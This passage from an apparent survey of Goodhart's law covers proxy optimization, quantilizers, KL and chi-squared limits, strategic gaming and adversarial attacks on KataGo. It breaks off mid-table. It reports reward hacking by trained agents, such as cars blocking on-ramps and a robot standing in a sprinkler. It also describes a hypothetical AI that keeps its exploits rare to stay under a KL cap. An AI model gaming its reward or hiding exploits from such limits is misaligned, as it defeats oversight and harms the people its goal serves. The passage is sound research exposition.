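- For every level of V, the affordable states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set, even if the attributes have no lowest values. This condition, called compactness, means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than that level.

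Under these assumptions, V ends up at or below any chosen level, provided that the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof starts with the feasible state that has the highest proxy value among those with V above the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the optimizer can lower an omitted attribute slightly and shift the freed resources to an included one, which raises the proxy further. The highest proxy values therefore lie only in states where V is below the chosen level.

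The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximizing a proxy is harmful and examines this theorem in detail. One of Neth's examples has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The goal is V = x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. The best feasible state has x and y both at 3.32, for a V of 6.64. The proxy instead drives y to its minimum, and the result depends on what that minimum is:

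| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering y from 0 to −100 frees only enough resources to raise x by 0.07. The optimizer makes this trade anyway, because the proxy gives no weight to y.

If the lowest possible y is 0, the proxy can even raise V. For someone who starts with x and y both at 2, V rises from 4 to 4.25, but for someone who starts with both at 3, it falls from 6 to 4.25.

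Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that the states become "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" goes further than their theorem. In any particular world with finite minimums, V can't fall below the value it takes when every attribute is at its minimum. The loss is unbounded only in the sense that lower minimums permit larger losses.

The paper's example has a small loss. A recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a V of 14.1 out of a possible 20. Making diversity negative would use up resources instead of freeing them, because resource use depends on the square of each attribute. The example therefore breaks the assumption that resource use rises with every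 attribute, and lowering the attributes' minimum values wouldn't increase the loss.

### When an assumption fails

If the goal V has a worst possible value, compactness fails, because every feasible state has a V at or above some sufficiently low level, and the set of feasible states is unbounded below. Neth shows that harm is still possible when V has a worst value. If V is 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1, optimizing the proxy still drives y to its minimum and can still leave people worse off, but the loss can't exceed 1.

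Diminishing returns help to satisfy the theorem's conditions rather than protect the goal, even though the optimizer gains less and less from each trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. They prove compactness under three conditions: each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows and eventually approaches zero; V and the cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive minimum. The included attributes then add less value as they grow, while each further cut to the omitted ones does at least as much damage as the one before.

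Constant returns can violate compactness. In another of Neth's examples, V = x + 2y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. If the proxy counts only y, maximizing it also maximizes V, however low x can go. But maximizing a proxy that counts only x would lower V without limit as the minimum of y fell. Without compactness, the theorem no longer implies that every proxy that omits something can do unlimited damage, but some still can.

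Updating the proxy during optimization breaks the assumption that it stays fixed. The optimizer may then never finish maximizing any one proxy, so the theorem doesn't determine where V ends up.

### Remedies and their price

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies. The simplest is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in V. In the example with happiness and beauty, someone who starts with both at 3 and keeps beauty there can raise happiness to 3.58, which brings V to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. The difficulty is preventing a system from affecting things that nobody has listed for it.

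As a second remedy, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system may sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, since the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste the resources it takes from omitted attributes. Under this assumption, each step improves V if the proxy always includes the most sensitive attributes and the system changes the world slowly enough between updates. The guarantee ends when the most sensitive omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the included ones.

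The third remedy combines the other two. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the others unchanged. This process converges to the best feasible state if the attributes don't have increasing returns and their costs don't have economies of scale.

Neth objects that these updates require knowing how sensitive V is to every attribute in every state. Anyone who could measure that would have little need for a proxy. He prefers the weaker rule of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether V is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the damage appears late or has several possible causes. The rule also requires that people be able to switch the system off.

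Neth also replaces compactness with two conditions that can apply even if the goal has a minimum. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then causes regret. The second, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then does net harm. Both results assume that the optimizer settles on a final state. In the example with happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds for someone who starts with both at 3 but not for someone who starts with both at 2. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the possible states, so it can show that harm will occur but not how much.

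A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weights them wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent whose objective, like its owners', includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which gives up all satisfaction to serve more meals. They prove that when the set of feasible states is bounded, the worst outcome wrong weights can cause is the least valuable state in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another.

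The loss depends heavily on how wrong the weights are. In the example with happiness and beauty, a proxy that gives happiness twice its proper weight ends with a V of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. If the lowest possible beauty is 0, the proxy has to weight happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty before it does as badly as one that ignores beauty.

### How this differs from heavy-tailed error

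Independent heavy-tailed errors and extremal failure can both make a proxy useless at high scores, but they affect V differently. With independent errors, the top scorers are mostly options with lucky measurements, so their average V returns to that of a random option. In the quadratic example, the error is u²/20, which depends only on the score, so every option that scores 40 has a V of −40.

Extremal failure also doesn't need a heavy tail. If scores from 0 to 40 are all equally common, the error never exceeds 80, but the top scorer's V is still close to −40, compared with an average of −6.7. With exponentially distributed scores, the error does have a heavy tail, but V falls without limit as selection gets stricter, rather than returning to its average, because the error isn't independent of the goal.

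The two problems also need different checks. Scoring the top option again would reveal a lucky measurement but not an extremal error, because that error recurs with each scoring. Detecting an extremal error requires measuring the goal itself for options with high proxy scores.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because there may be no sign of it under weak optimization. A Bayesian correction could handle it in principle, but only with a prior that assigns realistic probabilities to what happens outside the checked range. They doubt that anyone could trust a prior to account for the flaws in options that an optimizer has chosen because they score well under that same prior.

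## How far limits on distance from the reference distribution cap the loss

There may be no prior that people could trust outside the checked range, but such a prior matters less if the optimizer stays near the reference distribution Q. The density ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely option x is under the new distribution P than under Q. Developers can limit the ratio's largest value, its average over P, or the average of its logarithm over P. The average ratio minus one is the chi-squared divergence (χ²), and the average logarithm is the KL divergence. All three limits can cap losses, but they differ greatly in how well they protect against rare disasters.

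### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks options by their proxy value and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. The reference distribution might, for example, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. A 0.01-quantilizer would then choose among the top 1 percent of the things a person might do.

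A quantilizer discards the lower-ranked options and scales up the rest equally, so no option becomes more than 1/q times likelier. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, this gives

Σ P(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(x)c(x)

The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference distribution if q is 0.1, and at most 100 times if q is 0.01. This inequality holds however badly the proxy fails and whatever the tails of the error look like. According to MIRI's summary, no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the proxy.

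Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. It can choose an option only if that option is among the n draws, so it can't make any event more than n times as likely. With n = 256, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most one in 3,900.

*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the conditions behind Taylor's result, divides the goal V into the proxy U and a hidden effect the proxy misses. If hidden effects are never positive and average −k under Q, the quantilizer's expected V is at least its expected U minus k/q. Suppose U is standard normal and k is 0.01. Sampling from the top 10 percent guarantees an expected V of at least 1.65, and sampling from the top 3 percent guarantees at least 1.93. For the top 0.1 percent, the guarantee falls to −6.6, because the possible hidden loss has grown more than the proxy.

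This reasoning fails if hidden effects can also be good. Suppose that half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful half. The factor 1/q multiplies the expected harm before benefits offset it, which is 50 here. According to the essay, when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only imitating Q has a guarantee. If the hidden loss can never exceed a known amount, taking the top option has a guarantee too, and quantilizing may be needlessly cautious.

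Taylor also recognized a problem with repeated decisions. Suppose an agent makes six decisions, each among ten equally likely actions, and applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each one. The top tenth is a single action, so the agent is certain to produce one sequence out of a million. If the costs of the six decisions add up, the total is still at most ten times the reference cost. But if the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when six harmless-looking steps together disable a safeguard, its probability can rise a millionfold.

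### KL divergence and a light-tailed goal

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence, which is easy to compute. If the tails of V under Q are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

|E_P[V] − E_Q[V]| ≤ √(2σ² · KL)

The proof starts from a general inequality, valid for any t above 0:

t · E_P[V] ≤ KL + ln E_Q[e^(tV)]

If V is normal with mean zero, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2·KL)/σ gives the bound on gains, and the same argument applied to −V gives the bound on losses.

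Best-of-256 selection has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, so it can move the average V by at most 3.0σ. This bound is close to the real worst case. A proxy that ranked the options in exactly the wrong order would select the lowest V of the 256, which is on average 2.8σ below the mean if V is normally distributed.

The bound requires the assumption about V but none about the error, which can have heavy tails or depend on the goal in any way. Suppose that V is minus a loss, and the loss has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. This tail is still light, but a KL divergence of 4.5 nats could raise the average loss from 1 to 7.6, an increase of 6.6 standard deviations. A theorem by Kwa and colleagues, the second of their four on KL divergence, shows that if V is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average V, which returns to its original value as the divergence goes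 to zero.

### Enormous proxy rewards at almost no KL

Their first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high mean and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

To prove it, they take the part of the distribution above a threshold t, raise its total probability to c/t for some constant c, and let t grow. Take the earlier example of an error with a 1/t² tail, whose mean is 2. With c = 10, the results are:

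| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under Q | Chance under P | Average error under P | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 22 | 0.0000002 |

Raising the mean of a standard normal error by the same 20 points would take at least 200 nats.

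The difference comes from how much KL divergence it takes to produce a rare output more often. If an output has probability q under Q and the new policy produces it a small fraction α of the time, the KL divergence is roughly α ln(α/q), while the average score rises by α times the output's extra score. The policy gains a lot of score per nat when the extra score is large compared with ln(1/q). In a heavy tail, scores eventually outgrow that logarithm. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring text for one reward model, and even the highest score they found was small by this measure. The text was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

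The third theorem extends the first to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the reward model scores only the finished text. Kwa and colleagues reweight the finished texts by score and then construct a policy that produces them with the new probabilities. So if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from that model. If V is light-tailed, then by the second theorem such a policy's V stays close to its starting value, so the optimization produces no real gain but also no net harm.

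Optimization can do net harm if V itself has a heavy lower tail, because the first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including losses. If the losses in the reference distribution had the same 1/t² tail as the error in the table, a policy only 0.00015 nats away could raise the average loss from 2 to 22. A KL limit alone wouldn't prevent an optimizer from choosing that policy, but the optimizer would choose it only if the proxy rewarded outcomes with extreme losses.

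The theorems show that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence will more likely both grow, which may allow V to grow too. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe each exploit is. It can raise its average reward by making the exploits more severe, and stay under the cap by making them rarer or lowering the quality of its answers. Once the reward is large, lowering quality reduces reward less than exploiting less often does, so V probably ends near its starting value.

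Their fourth theorem covers a favorable case, in which V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Under the policy that maximizes E[U] − β·KL, the average V then grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero. That policy multiplies each option's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Because U = V + X, this factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), and because V and X are independent, V improves as if there were no error. If V starts out standard normal, its average becomes 1/β.

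The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. Suppose V is standard normal and the error X is exponential with a mean of 1. As the penalty β falls to 1, the average error grows to infinity while the average V rises only to 1. For smaller penalties, no best policy exists. The theorem needs the error's tail to be lighter than exponential, much as it must be when people select by a cutoff.

One remedy is to bound the reward, for example by clipping extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error when the true goal has heavy tails. For example, a stock-trading agent would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping threshold.

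### Chi-squared divergence and finite variance

If a quantity has finite variance, its average can't change by more than √χ² standard deviations under a chi-squared limit, even if its tails are heavy. In best-of-n selection, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is 127 for n = 256, so no such average can move by more than 11.3 standard deviations. The KL bound is much tighter, at 3.0 standard deviations, but it requires lighter tails.

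The same inequality, applied to the error, limits net harm, because net harm can't exceed the expected shortfall if the errors average zero under Q. Best-of-256 can therefore cause net harm of at most 11.3 times the standard deviation of the error.

For large n this limit grows as √(n/2). A better proof could not remove the √n growth, because Huang and colleagues construct a case in which regret is at least proportional to √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error. They put a large error on an output that is rare under Q but common enough to appear among n draws. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one output with a probability of 3/256, which it overrates by 1 point, enough to rank it first. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.11, yet best-of-256 selects that output 95 percent of the time. Low error in training therefore doesn't imply low regret after optimization.

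Designers often know the correlation between proxy and goal better than the size of the error. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that uses it. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations there. For any new policy,

(E_P[V] − E_Q[V]) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(E_P[U] − E_Q[U]) / σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The bound requires r to be positive and the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. It guarantees that V improves if the gain in U, measured in standard deviations, is larger than √((1 − r²) · χ²). A designer who knows r can check this condition without seeing V.

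The required correlation rises quickly with optimization pressure. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-n selection needs these correlations before the bound can rule out net harm:

| n | Gain in U (standard deviations) | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 11.28 | 0.97 |

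In the case with two independent standard normals, the correlation is 0.71 and best-of-256 raises V by 2.0 standard deviations. The bound doesn't guarantee this gain, because a correlation of 0.71 is also compatible with goals that do badly among the highest-scoring samples.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst such goal exactly. Their lower limit on the change in V, in standard deviations, is r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²), where g is the gain in U in standard deviations. With r = 0.71 and n = 256, this is a loss of 5.7 standard deviations. Their limit is tighter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, but both turn positive at the same point, so either can be used to certify the same policies as safe. Liu and colleagues train agents to do as well as possible against the worst goal, and report better worst-case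 results than with the earlier method. They also point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the goal where the reference policy never goes, so the goal can be arbitrarily bad there.

### Limiting actions or limiting where they lead

For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the limit to its occupancy measure, which records how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. Developers more commonly limit how far the agent's choice of action differs from the reference policy's in each state. The two limits are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they differ over many steps because small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on actions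 alone can guarantee an improvement in the goal.

They tested the limits in several simulations with flawed proxies. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, and the cars learned to block highway on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved freely. The pandemic proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, the glucose proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin, and a tomato-watering robot could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs:

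| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unlimited optimization did net harm in every simulation, and adding the occupancy limit turned the harm into a gain. That gain was about 85 percent of the attainable improvement in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11 percent in the pandemic one. These figures are favorable to all the limits because they use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A designer who could see only the proxy would have to choose the strength some other way.

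### Stopping early

Developers can stop training before performance on the goal starts to fall, instead of penalizing distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It treats each policy as a point in space, given by its occupancy measure, and each reward function as a direction. To use the rule, the designer has to know an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's.

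A training step almost exactly in the proxy's direction also raises every goal within an angle θ of it. When training reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn away from that direction, and each unit of distance yields less proxy reward. The rule is to stop when that yield falls below sin θ times its highest possible value (half, for an angle of 30 degrees), because past this point at least one goal within the angle would start to fall. The rule has the same geometry as the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, with ordinary distance in place of √χ² and the cosine of the angle in place of the correlation.

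Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases without early stopping, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because training often stopped when the true reward would have kept rising.

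The required angle θ is also harder to estimate than a correlation under the reference policy, because it depends on everything the agent could do, including things nobody has seen it do. If the designer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

### What a tighter limit costs

The KL bound for a light-tailed goal limits gains exactly as much as losses. At a divergence of 4.5 nats, even a perfect proxy can't raise the average V by more than 3.0σ. Doubling that limit takes four times the divergence, about as much as choosing the best of 220 million options would produce.

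How serious this is depends on the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor policy fundamentally limits performance, while loosening the penalty lets the agent exploit the proxy's errors again. A limit that prevents net harm can therefore still leave high regret.

Rare disasters make the trade-off harsher. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under Q and costs 10,000 points, for an expected cost of 0.01. The table shows how much each limit allows if a developer sets it at the value that best-of-256 selection reaches:

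| Limit | Value at best-of-256 | Highest probability of the event | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 256 | 0.026% | 2.6 |
| χ² divergence | 127 | 1.1% | 113 |
| KL divergence | 4.5 nats | 38% | 3,800 |

Best-of-256 satisfies all three limits, so the strictest figure applies to it. A model trained by reinforcement learning to the same KL divergence of 4.5 nats has only the weakest guarantee. To keep the event's probability to 0.026 percent with a KL limit alone, the developer would have to set the limit at about 0.0012 nats. The average of a light-tailed V could then change by no more than 0.05σ, so the limit would prevent nearly all useful training.

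*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies limits between these extremes, using Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same numerical limit becomes stricter. Zhang and colleagues prove that limits of order above 1 keep the average proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails where KL limits do not, though the class excludes power laws such as 1/t². In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to a gold reward than KL did.

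KL divergence can also stay small when a model's behavior changes greatly in one kind of situation. Suppose a model behaves exactly as before on 999 prompts in 1,000, but on the remaining one it always gives an answer that used to have a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is 0.014 nats, less than a hundredth of what choosing the best of ten random answers would produce. The chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, and the largest density ratio is a million. Whether the change matters depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a drug dose, the model may do serious harm while its average quality hardly changes.

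None of these limits helps much when the bad option is not unusual under the reference distribution. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, which mostly generate images, notes that under a KL penalty, the relative probabilities of outputs that the reference model finds equally likely depend only on their proxy scores. If one output scores 3β higher than another, it becomes about 20 times as likely, even if it is worse.

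The guarantees for rare events also depend on how often the reference policy causes disasters, which developers may not know. A test of 10,000 outputs will probably miss an event that occurs once in a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is at most one in a million, developers would need about three million outputs without a disaster, and best-of-256 selection could still make the event up to 256 times as likely.

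## Proxies exploited by an agent with its own goal

In adversarial failure, a second agent with its own goal W exploits someone's selection on the proxy U. Best-of-256 selection finds a one-in-a-million disaster only by chance, but an agent that profits from the disaster will look for it. The possible loss therefore depends much more on what that agent can do than on how accurate the proxy usually is.

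### Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which the regulator rewards the agent from cases in which the agent pursues its own aims without a reward. They link the unrewarded cases to Campbell's law. According to this law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor.

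In this model of the law, the agent chooses its metric after seeing the regulator's. The regulator selects on U = V + X, where V is the regulator's goal and X is the error, so the agent selects on W·X, its own goal multiplied by that error. This product is high when W and X are both high or both very negative. The regulator then selects for high U, which discards most options with a very negative X. The remaining options tend to have a high W.

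Suppose V, W and X are independent standard normal variables, and the agent keeps only the options where W·X is at least 1. Their average W is 0, so this selection alone gains the agent nothing. But among the kept options that score 4 on the proxy, the average W is about 1.15, and the average V is 1.82, compared with 2 if the agent had done nothing. The regulator loses little because options with a high W don't tend to have a low V in this model. If they did, the loss would be larger.

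In a cobra effect, the regulator offers an incentive that adds U to the agent's existing goals. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed" history, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the reward, until there were more cobras than before. In what they call a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked, as the breeders did. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, and its selection worsens regression to the mean or leads to extremal failure. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on the test scores of the people he hires could cause one just by hiring the top scorers.

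### The worst plan within reach

Suppose a regulator accepts any plan with a U of at least c. Among the plans it can reach that will pass, the agent proposes the one with the highest W. In the worst case, W is the exact opposite of V, so the agent proposes the one with the lowest V. If more plans come within the agent's reach, that lowest V can only fall or stay the same.

A plan passes if its proxy score U is at least c. Since U is the plan's true value V plus the proxy's error X, a passing plan has a V of at least c − X. The agent can't push V below c minus the largest overestimate among the plans it can reach. The proxy's average error doesn't appear in this limit. If a proxy is right about 99,999 plans and overrates one by 1,000 points, its average error is 0.01 points, but an agent that can reach the overrated plan can push V up to 1,000 points below c.

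An agent whose goal merely differs from V can't do worse than this and may do much better. With greater reach, it could even find a plan that is better for both sides.

An agent also has to find the bad plan. Suppose one plan in 100,000 passes and is bad, and the agent tries plans at random:

| Plans tried | Chance of finding a bad plan that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
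| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A better proxy delays the agent but may not stop it. If the regulator blocks 99 percent of the bad plans, an agent that tries a million plans still finds an unblocked bad one about 10 percent of the time, and an agent that tries a hundred million almost always finds one.

A skilled agent can also achieve more than random guessing in the same number of tries. Suppose a bad plan requires five correct choices with ten possibilities each. Guessing all five at once takes 100,000 tries on average, but an agent that can tell after each choice whether it was right needs at most 50. Best-of-n selection makes no event more than n times as likely, but that bound doesn't apply to this kind of search because the agent isn't drawing whole plans at random.

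The damage the agent can eventually do depends on how harmful the bad plans can be. If none of them does more than 50 points of damage, the loss is at most 50 points per plan. But if the chance that a bad plan does more than t points of damage is 1/t², the worst of 100 bad plans will typically do around 10 points and the worst of 10,000 around 100. The loss then has no limit as long as the agent can keep finding new plans.

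### When gaming costs more than it gains

Most people who game a measure stop when the cost gets too high. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant can then change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will change his features if that gets him accepted at a cost below 2. So gaming can cause a wrong acceptance only if changing the person's original features into ones the rule accepts costs less than 2.

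In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with more books do better. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants families that own at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. A family will buy 99 books for 1.98, but not 100, which would cost 2. If the school admits anyone with 100 books, a family that started with one can get in. If it requires 199, families that started with 100 will buy the other 99, and families that started with 99 won't bother. The school then admits exactly the families it wants, though some of them have to buy books they don't want.

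This works because the school knows what gaming costs and every family pays the same price. It also depends on how much families value a place at the school. If a place became ten times as valuable, families would buy up to 999 books, and nearly everyone would meet the threshold of 199.

Hardt and colleagues show how to learn such a threshold efficiently from examples when the costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that each set of features has a value, and the cost of a change is the new value minus the old one, or zero if that is negative. They prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, because for any two sets of features, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. That is true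 of books, which anyone can throw away, but not of most things. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), researchers usually measure the cost by a statistical distance, which makes a change cost the same in both directions.

The method doesn't seem to need exact costs. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They deliberately gave it somewhat wrong costs, and it still beat a standard classifier when spammers did even a small amount of gaming.

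### When some people are better at gaming

Raising the threshold works less well if people differ in how easily they can game the measure, because a high score may then reflect either quality or skill at gaming. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a designer who tries to estimate each person's V from manipulated data. People game more when the data matter more, so that

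U = V + mβγ

where β is the weight the designer puts on the data, γ is the person's gaming ability, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. The designer's estimate of V is β·U plus a constant. Her loss is the average squared error of that estimate, which is a different measure from shortfall, regret or net harm.

If gaming ability is unrelated to V and the designer corrects for the average amount of gaming, her loss as a fraction of the variance of V is

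(1 − β)² + k²β⁴

where k is m times the standard deviation of γ, divided by the standard deviation of V. The first term is the loss from giving the data less than full weight, and the second is the loss from gaming. A designer who learned her rule from honest data would choose β = 1. If she kept re-estimating the rule from the latest data, she might settle at a lower weight that fits the behavior it produces. The table shows the loss under each policy:

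| k | Weight of 1 | Weight that re-estimation settles on | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than the one re-estimation settles on. Lowering the weight slightly from that level makes the estimate only negligibly worse for the existing data but discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative.

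The loss is finite under any of these policies if gaming ability is limited. If k can grow without limit, so can the loss with a weight of 1. The loss with the best weight never exceeds 1, because the designer can always ignore the data and give everyone the average estimate, for a loss of exactly 1.

### Agents that exploit more as they improve

In the reach model, a gradual increase in ability can cause a sudden loss. Suppose an honest plan has U = 10 and V = 10, while an exploit has V = −20 and a U equal to the agent's skill. An agent that maximizes U will choose the honest plan while its skill is below 10. Once its skill passes 10, it switches to the exploit, and V drops from 10 to −20 although U has hardly changed.

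Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such drops by training agents of different abilities on the same flawed proxies. They designed nine proxies for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, glucose control and an Atari game. The agents' networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The agents had no goal other than the proxy, so the experiment tests the effect of greater ability without a hostile opponent. It is debatable whether such agents should count as adversaries.

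Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the agents' behavior changed abruptly at some network size. One of the four was the blocked on-ramp described earlier, where the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer.

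Longer training, finer control and better information also lowered the true reward in some tests, but greater ability generally raised it in one test on the Atari game. There, a proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks generally survived longer and so scored more points.

Proxy and goal were positively correlated in most cases even when agents exploited the proxy, so a check on ordinary behavior would have missed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they report performed close to chance on at least one of five tasks.

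### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from each position. That estimate is a proxy U for its real chance V, and an opponent can try to steer the game into positions where U is badly wrong.

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to do this by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see its weights. Their first attack took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. When they added a rule against premature passing, the attack lost all 1,000 games.

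They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against the uncorrected KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before it lost the ring.

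The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats the Go program KataGo because it trained specifically against KataGo. An agent's general skill is therefore a bad guide to how well it can exploit a particular proxy.

KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against the improved program. In a follow-up study, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, each against newly trained attackers:

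| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched by the defender per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
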